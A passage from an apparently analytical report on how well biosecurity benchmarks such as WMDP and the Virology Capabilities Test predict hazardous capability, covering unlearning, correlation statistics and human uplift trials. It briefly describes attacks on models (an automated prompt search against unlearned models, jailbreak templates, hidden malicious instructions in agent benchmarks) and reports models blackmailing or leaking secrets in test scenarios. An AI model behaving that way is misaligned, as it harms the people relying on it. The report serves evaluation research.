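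Researchers could learn more by removing knowledge of a single subject, such as viral vectors, and checking whether scores fall further on the private questions about that subject than on the other private questions. They could also compare the private questions with harmless virology questions of the same difficulty. If scores on the private, hazardous questions followed the public benchmark more closely than scores on the harmless ones did, topic damage would be a much less convincing explanation.

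The experiment also doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the altered models' activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also tried an automated attack that searches for text to make a model answer. It worked on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the altered version after 2,500 steps. However, they tried this attack with just one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. When they applied RMU to another model and retrained it on the cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered.

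That recovery could mean that the model had learned the material again. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test that avoids this problem. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and then ask it about the others. Retraining shouldn't teach the model facts that aren't in the retraining data, so if it can now answer, unlearning probably hadn't removed them. For every method tested, including RMU, accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining was well above half its level before unlearning.

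So a low public score may correctly predict a low private score while the model still contains much of the hazardous knowledge. That may be good enough for judging the risk from someone who can only send the model questions, but both scores are misleading if someone can download and retrain it. Li and colleagues say their experiment demonstrates that models with lower WMDP scores "are less capable for malicious use". This claim is too strong, because they measured only whether the models could answer more hazardous quiz questions.

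Evaluators usually want to know what a score implies for a model that hasn't been through unlearning. Such a model may score low because it is small or because its developer removed certain documents from its training data, and neither is much like having its activations disrupted. The experiment also didn't test the reverse, whether teaching a model the public material would raise its private score.

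### Answering without the question

All of this assumes that a WMDP score reflects knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by giving three models the four possible answers to each WMDP biology question without the question. The models chose correctly 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, at least for the highest scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. Even always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Question writers often qualify the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones.

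O'Brien and colleagues labeled a question a shortcut if all three models answered it correctly from the options alone. Shortcuts made up 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%), which left a "robust" subset of 868. They also made a stricter *cloze* version, in which the model never sees the options together. The model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. They excluded 197 questions that don't work in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and kept 1,076.

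The study mainly tested whether developers can keep a model ignorant of dual-use biology by filtering its training data. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about the subject. A strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A weaker version restored documents for the last phase of training if a second program classified them as harmless. Filtering had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities.

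| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | about chance |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | about chance |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

The filtered models score at about chance on the cloze version but still get about 40% on the full benchmark. An evaluator who saw only the 40% might conclude that the models had learned a fair amount of hazardous biology. Comparisons between models can be misleading too. Google's Gemma-3 4B scores eight points higher than the unfiltered model on the full benchmark but very slightly lower on the cloze version.

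The team checked whether the filtered models were simply less used to multiple-choice tests. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items raised scores on the robust questions by about two points for both filtered and unfiltered models, so the gap between them remained. The researchers also trained filtered models on biology papers they had rewritten to be false, expecting scores to fall, but in many cases scores rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the answers. If they are right, a model's WMDP score can rise even when the model has learned nothing true.

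The shortcut questions still have some value. The strong filter lowered scores on them by 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the robust questions. If only length and phrasing mattered, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference. In some of these questions, probably only one option is true, and a model needs to know some biology to recognize it. The robust subset is harder to guess, but it probably leaves out some questions that do test knowledge.

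In the audit, models that had never learned the material scored about 40%, but the three models treated with RMU in the RMU experiment scored between 31% and 34%. These three seem to have lost both their knowledge of biology and the ability to use cues in the answers. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it fits the idea that RMU disrupts everything a model does with a topic.

O'Brien and colleagues found something similar with circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. They wrote a 1,000-question test that let the model first read a passage containing the answer. Filtered models did well, but models that had been through circuit breaking did badly, which looks more like an inability to read about the subject than ignorance of it.

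The 122 private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, so they probably contain similar cues. If so, some of the agreement between the two sets may come from their shared format, the same problem Desai and colleagues found across benchmarks in general. The holder of the private questions could check this by running the options-only test on them.

### From recall to planning and action

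Even with better questions, the biology part of WMDP would mostly test whether a model remembers facts. O'Brien and colleagues say it doesn't directly measure dangerous biological capability, which may also require interpreting images or using tools. The cybersecurity part is somewhat closer to practical work, because hundreds of its questions require the model to read code or interpret network traffic. This may be one reason GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology but only 55.3% on cybersecurity in 2024.

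Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that a bioweapons project is more likely to fail for lack of equipment and materials than for lack of facts. They replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment less of an obstacle, that some knowledge helps people get around such obstacles, and that knowing about worse pathogens raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but an evaluator can't use them to decide how much a score should count, since a model may know the facts and be unable to combine them.

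Poor recall on WMDP also doesn't rule out help from a model that can look things up. The filtered models that answered questions correctly after reading a passage would presumably do the same if given a search tool or a paper uploaded by the user. O'Brien and colleagues add that such a model would probably give limited uplift, because the user could search for the same information directly. That argument is reasonable when the answer is in one easily found document, but less convincing when the task requires combining 50 documents. A test of single facts doesn't measure a model's ability to do that.

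The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Most of WMDP's biology questions address finding information, and a few address troubleshooting. The review also warns against extrapolating from a single benchmark or a single group of users.

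### How researchers use WMDP now

GPT-4's WMDP biology score already left little room for improvement in 2024, and the best models are now far more capable, so WMDP can no longer do much to rule out danger in a leading model. It is now used mainly in unlearning research, where the models are usually smaller and the aim is to lower the score. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) uses accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions to measure how much a model has forgotten, and MMLU to measure how much it has kept. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) also uses these two subsets, with MMLU to detect side effects.

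Some of this research has moved away from the original design. Li and colleagues kept the benchmark's questions out of the unlearning process because they wanted methods that remove a whole area of knowledge. *EvoMU* (2026) uses the WMDP biology questions as the material to forget, then measures success by accuracy on the same questions. A model could do well on this test by unlearning 1,273 particular answers, so a good result would not show whether its hazardous knowledge had changed. The forgetting score is one minus accuracy, and higher scores are meant to be better, but a model that knew nothing would guess and score about 0.75. To score much higher, a model would have to avoid the right answers, which usually means that it can still recognize them.

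Newer tests are more demanding measures of risk in leading models. The review reports that the best model in the Virology Capabilities Test study scored 43.8% on troubleshooting questions, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. ABC-Bench replaces questions with tasks such as designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots, and every AI agent tested beat the median human expert. BioVeil MATRIX, another recent test, examines AI systems that work as scientific agents. The review cites it as evidence that tools and planning software can make a system more capable than its underlying model. WMDP would miss this difference because it tests a model's answers to questions without any such tools.

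WMDP hardly applies to some biological AI systems, because a multiple-choice test in English can't measure what they can design. Models such as Evo 2 learn from DNA sequences and generate new ones. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory.

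## Correlation across models and the part played by general capability

The WMDP unlearning experiment altered a few models and compared them with the originals. Most researchers who want to know whether two tests agree use an easier method. They give both tests to many existing models and calculate how closely the scores correlate. If the models that do well on a danger-adjacent benchmark also do well on a hazardous evaluation, the benchmark looks like a good proxy.

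The usual statistic is the *Pearson correlation*, r. For proxy scores x and target scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A model that scores above average on both tests, or below average on both, raises r, while a model that scores above average on only one lowers it. If the points on a graph of the two scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, r is 1, and if they show no straight-line trend, r is 0.

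*Spearman's rank correlation*, ρ, is the same calculation applied to the models' ranks. If two tests rank five models identically except that they swap the top two, ρ is 0.90. Researchers often prefer ranks because scores bunch together near a test's maximum, which makes the relationship between two tests' scores curve. Neither statistic gives the target score to expect from a given proxy score, since every model could score 30 points lower on the target without changing the correlation.

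Almost any two tests of AI models correlate. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A correlation of 0.7 between a virology proxy and a hazardous evaluation is therefore about what one would expect from two tests with no special connection.

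### The shared factor

Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Age is a *confounder*, a third variable that affects both. For AI models, the obvious confounder is general capability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much general capability affects scores on safety benchmarks. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as medicine, commonsense reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark scores. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and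 the scores on each safety benchmark.

Ren and colleagues included WMDP among the benchmarks they tested. They reversed its score so that a model with less hazardous knowledge counts as safer, so their published correlations for WMDP are negative. Measured by plain accuracy, its correlation with general capability was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The 12 ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average, but this comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the general capability score combines 12 tests and so contains less noise than any one of them.

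They also correlated WMDP scores with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models. The correlations were 0.911, 0.830 and 0.857. Training compute alone could therefore have been used to rank the models on hazardous biology in almost the same order as WMDP.

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. They concluded that WMDP isn't prone to it, because a more capable model gets a worse reversed score. That is correct for their purpose, but the same numbers are a problem for anyone who wants to use WMDP as a proxy, because they suggest that the benchmark measures little about weapons-related capability that a general test wouldn't.

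Newer studies, mostly of ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, still find one dominant factor. It accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 79.4% across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting. The share was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a wider but less complete set of scores. The share depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included, but *AI Cartography* (2026) seems right to call it "naive" to assume that each benchmark measures its own separate ability.

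This factor partly reflects release date, which explained about half of its variation in Zhu's data. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks have scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Researchers can therefore easily get a high correlation, deliberately or not, by including a few old, weak models. That correlation is much less useful to a buyer or regulator comparing models released around the same time.

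### Taking general capability out

A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of equal general capability. Suppose a proxy x and a hazardous evaluation y correlate at 0.90 across a group of models. The proxy correlates with general capability g at 0.95, and the hazardous evaluation correlates with it at 0.93. Then

partial r = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √[(1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)]

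= (0.90 − 0.95 × 0.93) / √(0.0975 × 0.1351)

= 0.0165 / 0.1148 ≈ 0.14

If the two tests had only general capability in common, their correlation would be 0.95 × 0.93, or 0.88, which is barely lower than the observed 0.90.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one score explains in another. In this example, the proxy alone explains 81% of the variation in the hazardous scores, general capability alone explains 86.5%, and the two together explain 86.8%. An evaluator would have predicted the hazardous scores better by using an ordinary benchmark instead of the proxy.

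Researchers rarely know a correlation to within 0.02, and when the original correlations are this high, an error of that size can change the partial correlation substantially. If the proxy and the hazardous evaluation had correlated at 0.92, the partial correlation would have been 0.32, and at 0.88 it would have been slightly negative.

A noisy measure of general capability causes a different error. Suppose the proxy and the target have nothing in common beyond general capability, so that they correlate at 0.88, but a fifth of the variation in the capability scores is noise. Their correlations with measured capability then drop from 0.95 and 0.93 to about 0.85 and 0.83, and the partial correlation is 0.60, which wrongly suggests that the proxy adds a great deal beyond general capability. This is a strong reason to build the control from many benchmarks, as Ren and colleagues did, rather than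 from one. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) can help because it places models on a single capability scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks.

It may be better to measure directly how much the proxy improves a forecast. Zhu did this for four benchmarks of paid professional or agent-style work, predicting each from the other 11 benchmarks in the set. A plain average of those 11 scores explained 77% of the variation in the held-out benchmark. Summarizing them with three factors instead raised this to 81%. The gain was clear in linear models but reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. An evaluator with access to a hazardous test could run the same comparison by predicting the hazardous scores from a general index, adding the proxy, and checking whether the errors shrink for models left out of the fitting. Nobody seems to have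 published such a result.

### The case for using the proxy anyway

A proxy can predict a target score without having a special connection to it. In a school with children of all ages, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, if general capability raises both proxy and target scores, a high proxy score is a reason to expect a high target score.

The best evidence for this comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law predicts how a model's performance changes with the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers normally fit one by training a series of models themselves, which is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families that other people had already released. They reduced the models' scores on standard benchmarks to three components,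 which together accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first component, general capability, accounted for nearly 80%. The second leaned toward reasoning and the third toward programming.

They then predicted performance on harder tasks with an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = h / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three component scores, h sets the maximum, and the fitting procedure chooses the β weights and α. The S-shape matters because performance on a hard task may stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. For most tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models with the smallest training runs and tested it on the 30 with the largest. It predicted the stronger models' performance well, including on some tasks that earlier researchers had thought would improve too suddenly to forecast. They also published their curves in advance,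 and the predictions remained accurate for models released over the following months.

Researchers have used simple question-and-answer benchmarks to predict scores on two collections of agent tasks. The predictions for GPT-4 were accurate even though they were fitted only to much weaker models. This is roughly what an evaluator wants from a danger-adjacent benchmark, which is also an easier test standing in for a harder one.

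There are two reasons for caution. The agent forecasts were tested only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection, and on GPT-4 alone for the other. The predictors were also ordinary benchmarks, so the result supports general capability as a predictor at least as much as it supports specialized proxies. However, programming scores carried a lot of weight in the agent predictions, so a well-chosen specific skill can help.

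### When the shared factor stops helping

The forecast relies on developers continuing to build models as they did before. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant factor, both of which would produce the same correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, many unrelated abilities rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the training.

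Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent explanation. After general capability, the next component in its data mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from other developers' models. The Claude models were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's known priorities. The component was only borderline significant.

If the contingent explanation is even partly right, a proxy and a hazardous evaluation agree only while developers keep improving both skills. Developers have an obvious reason to stop improving weapons-related knowledge. They can filter hazardous biology out of a model's training data while keeping its other abilities intact. The filtered model would then score as high on a general benchmark as an unfiltered one, which would be a false alarm. A virology proxy would avoid this false alarm only if the filter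 also removed the material the proxy tests.

The opposite case is worse. A small model trained mainly on pathogen research would have mediocre general scores, and its proxy score might be mediocre too if the proxy covered other parts of virology, but it could be unusually good at the dangerous task. Evaluators relying on the proxy would then miss the danger, even if the proxy had correlated at 0.90 with the hazardous evaluation across ordinary chat models.

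A high correlation can't rule this out, because the groups of models that researchers test contain few filtered or specialized ones. Researchers should deliberately include some. These models would have more or less hazardous knowledge than their general capability predicts, so testing them would show which of the two the proxy follows and make the partial correlation much easier to estimate. Ren and colleagues make the related recommendation that researchers recalculate these correlations regularly as new training techniques come into use.

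### Too few models

Even the plain correlation is uncertain when the number of models is small. With 12 independent models and r = 0.90, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. For the partial correlation of 0.14, the same 12 models would give an interval from about −0.50 to 0.68, so the true value could be substantially negative, zero or substantially positive. Reliably distinguishing a partial correlation of 0.14 from zero would take nearly 400 models, more than most hazardous evaluations will ever be run on.

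*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways to test how persuasive models are, repeats earlier advice to use at least ten models when checking whether benchmarks agree. It tests 15, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero. Fifteen models are enough, as the paper says, to tell strong agreement from none, but too few to measure levels of agreement in between.

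Developers' safety reports often compare even fewer models. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta tested its own model, CWM, and three others on both the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT). The HPCT covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider high priorities, and Meta classes it as a test of high-risk rather than dual-use capability. This comes unusually close to comparing a proxy with a more hazardous test. Meta also gave the models several cybersecurity tests. The table includes two of them, Cybench and a set of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, which is scored here by the average share of intermediate steps completed. All figures are percentages.

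| Model | VCT | HPCT | Cybench | Hack The Box steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7 | 48.1 | 27.5 | 41.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.7 | 33.2 | 25.0 | 53.7 |
| CWM | 23.8 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 41.0 |

The four models rank in the same order on the two biology tests, and their scores correlate at 0.95. Scores on the two hacking tests in the table correlate at −0.67, with Llama 4 Maverick last on one and first on the other. Four models are too few to conclude that proxies work in biology and mislead in cybersecurity. The 95% interval is about −0.09 to nearly 1 for the biology pair and −0.99 to 0.82 for the hacking pair, so both pairs could have the same moderate correlation.

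These intervals also assume independent models, but many models belong to the same family, and a leaderboard may list the same model at several reasoning settings. If 12 models provide only as much information as six independent ones, the interval around 0.90 widens to about 0.33 to 0.99. Researchers can keep one version of each model, as Zhu did in a check that reduced 96 configurations to 89, or leave out one developer at a time and see how much the result changes.

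### Judging and acting

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues demonstrates these problems most clearly. They tested whether a developer choosing a model for an AI agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They reran four benchmarks with the official code on up to 22 models from nine developers, though they ran AgentDojo on only five models. In R-Judge, a model judges records of other agents' behavior, while in the other three benchmarks it acts as the agent itself. AgentHarm tests whether the model carries out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

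The results showed that scores for judging whether behavior is safe can't replace scores for acting safely. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, 0.89 out of 1. It was also the worst at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge, correctly passing only 4% of them. This mismatch may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can look well behaved. The two acting benchmarks with enough models to compare also disagreed, with a rank correlation of −0.33.

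The correlations also changed as more models were added. For example, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. Removing one developer's models from the 18 changes that second figure to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. Similarly, one R-Judge measure correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 among the first nine models but at 0.16 among 20.

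In another comparison, more capable models looked less safe in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 across 21 models, but +0.07 across 19 newer ones. The intervals are wide enough that the change could be due to chance, as Wang and colleagues note.

The uncertainty came mainly from which models happened to be in the group, not from noisy tests. When Wang and colleagues split the questions in each of the main benchmarks in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.96. Fixing the problem would therefore require more models from more developers rather than longer tests.

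The audit also shows that a partial correlation can establish little with so few models. A composite of two general-knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success on simulated customer-service tasks. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for that composite, no safety benchmark had a detectable relation with task success, and the largest estimate had an absolute value of 0.23. But with 18 models, they had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger, so the audit could miss a fair amount of extra information in a safety score.

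All of these benchmarks measure model behavior, which depends on a developer's choices about safety training. Capability scores probably agree with one another more than these scores did. The lesson about small groups applies to both kinds of score, since the arithmetic is the same whatever the tests measure.

### Ceilings, noise and new models

A test can't rank models that get the same score. When Wang and colleagues tried to trick models into harmful answers with a single prompt template, 11 of 22 refused every request, and the results correlated at 0.50 with AgentHarm after adjustment for general knowledge. Averaging over three templates separated the models and raised the correlation to 0.72. Models can also tie at the bottom of the scale. None of Meta's four models fully broke into any of the ten Hack The Box machines, so a correlation based on complete break-ins would have been undefined,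 and the models can be compared only by the partial credit in the table.

A milder version of this affects any group of similar models. Suppose a proxy and a target correlate at 0.90 across models of all sizes. Among models whose proxy scores are only a third as spread out, the correlation falls to about 0.57, even though the underlying relation hasn't changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers such a group, 13 recent open models that all scored between 48.3% and 61% on the human pathogen test. The top five were within one point of each other, or one question on the 100-question test. Beam came first on that test, joint third on the text-only virology questions, eighth in molecular biology and eleventh on each of two agent tasks involving DNA design. Decisions about new models usually involve a narrow group like this, where a proxy is least useful for telling models apart.

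Unreliable tests lower correlations too. Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that isn't noise. If a proxy has a reliability of 0.8 and a hazardous evaluation 0.7, their expected correlation can't exceed √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if they measure the same ability. Hazardous evaluations are often short because expert questions are expensive, and scores on agent tasks are especially noisy. On one of the two DNA tasks, which has only ten items, Beam averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when only the best of its three attempts at each item counted. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* deals with this problem by excluding benchmarks that ranked models unreliably.

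Agent scores also vary with the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), data from a single benchmark are generally not enough to separate a model's ability from the effects of its scaffold and tasks. These effects can shift scores considerably, but they cancel out when every model runs under the same conditions. Researchers who correlate a proxy with an agent task should therefore avoid combining scores from different companies' reports.

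The hardest problem is extrapolation, because evaluators usually want to judge a model stronger than any of those that produced the correlation. If none of the earlier models could do the dangerous task, the correlation covers only degrees of failure and may change once models begin to succeed. Ruan and colleagues' procedure, fitting on weaker models and testing on stronger ones, is the best check available. The strongest model in their agent tests was GPT-4, and today's leading models are far more capable. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat the check with each new generation, using scores on dangerous tasks that outsiders almost never see.

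## Benchmark scores and what people achieve with AI help

All of these correlations compare one test of a model with another. Whether a novice could produce a pathogen with AI help also depends on the novice, so researchers can only find out how well a benchmark score predicts what people achieve by giving them the model and watching what they do. Two teams published such studies in February 2026. One had novices work in a laboratory and the other had them solve problems on a screen, and the results seem hard to reconcile at first.

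### What the Virology Capabilities Test predicts

The VCT has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. In the version most evaluators use, the test-taker sees several statements about a laboratory problem and has to pick out every true one. There is no partial credit, so someone who guessed at random on each of five statements would get the question right about 3% of the time.

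OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025, against the virologists' 22.1%. It beat 94% of them on questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61%, which Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes as level with teams of top virologists. On the text-only questions, an unreleased model that SecureBio tested for its developer outscored every expert in the comparison.

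If a model can solve practical virology problems about twice as often as a virologist, we would expect a beginner who can consult it all day to get much further in a laboratory than one who can't.

For that prediction to hold, however, the beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well. The model then has to answer as accurately as it would if a virologist had written the question. The beginner also has to recognize a good answer and carry it out by hand. The VCT tests only the model's answer, and only for questions that experts wrote.

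### The Active Site trial

The best test of the prediction so far is the 153-participant trial that the CSIS guide cites. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They registered the design and main outcome in advance.

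The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had some scientific background, since most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on the VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of questions about cloning DNA, which makes the trial unusually relevant to danger-adjacent benchmarks. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

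The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three were the "core" tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions or human help. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

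Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

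The last row shows the main outcome, which is based on nine people, four with AI and five without. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three times in four.

Cell culture had the clearest difference. The AI group had a success rate of 68.8%, against 55.3% for the internet group (P = 0.059), and succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). This comparison is a little less trustworthy, because participants decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in.

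Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that uses results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, though still a good estimate for planning the next trial.

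They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22, all except the completion of molecular cloning. That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because someone who reaches a task's fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead is counted again at later steps. A separate model of how far people got in each task accounts for this and gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

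### How much the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group completed the core tasks, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with a conventional two-sided test.

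The results suggest that people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. Active Site explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of success at the three tasks, which is right only if success at each is unrelated to success at the others. In the internet group, about 14 of the 76 people finished molecular cloning and about 9 produced the virus. If the two were unrelated, we would expect one or two people to have managed both. Five did, and all five had also succeeded at cell culture.

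Some novices were much better than the rest at all the tasks. This matters for judging risk because an attack needs only one capable person. The average over 77 volunteers could stay low even if AI made the most able few dangerous. With four or five successes per group, the trial can't show whether AI helped those few.

An earlier, smaller study found a larger but even less certain difference. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory a three-day task of getting bacteria to make a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance about a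 quarter of the time.

After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, according to the paper, though its own counts for the internet group add up to two. Experts also gave hints to people who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and don't claim a significant effect. They think researchers doing such studies should record in detail where and why people fail, rather than pursue statistical significance. That advice suits a study of ten people, but larger trials are still worth running because a developer deciding whether a model is safe needs to know how big the effect is.

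### The on-screen study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), at Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions, reported much larger effects in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their participants worked on eight sets of biology problems entirely by computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the longer design and coding tasks, mostly one each.

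Across all tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues summarize this as 4.16 times the accuracy (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the virologists' 22.2% in this study. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. The largest gain was on one of ABC-Bench's DNA design tasks, where scores rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

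The comparison with experts favors the novices, who often had far longer than the 15 to 30 minutes the experts had for each question. But the internet-only novices had the same extra time and scored close to chance, so time alone doesn't explain the AI group's results.

AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem. The AI group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key research paper, and they suspect that this left participants to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding and understanding information that a novice would otherwise miss. Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

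Models working alone often beat novices who were using models. On a test of molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. On both tests, novices could have scored higher by copying a good model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%, though a few participants had found its questions posted online.

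The critique *Novice Uplift?* objects that a multiplier of four is less impressive than it sounds, because people with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. That is a fair correction to the headline, but virologists also get many of these questions wrong, so a low score doesn't show that the help was useless.

A more serious limitation is that the study measured its outcome largely with the benchmark itself. Models were already known to do well on the VCT, and the study found that people with access to those models did better on it. This confirms that novices can get some of the knowledge out of a model, which was far from certain, but it can't show that the knowledge is useful in a laboratory.

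### Comparing 4.16 with 1.42

The two headline numbers are different kinds of ratio. If a proportion p₀ of people succeed without AI and p₁ succeed with it, then

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

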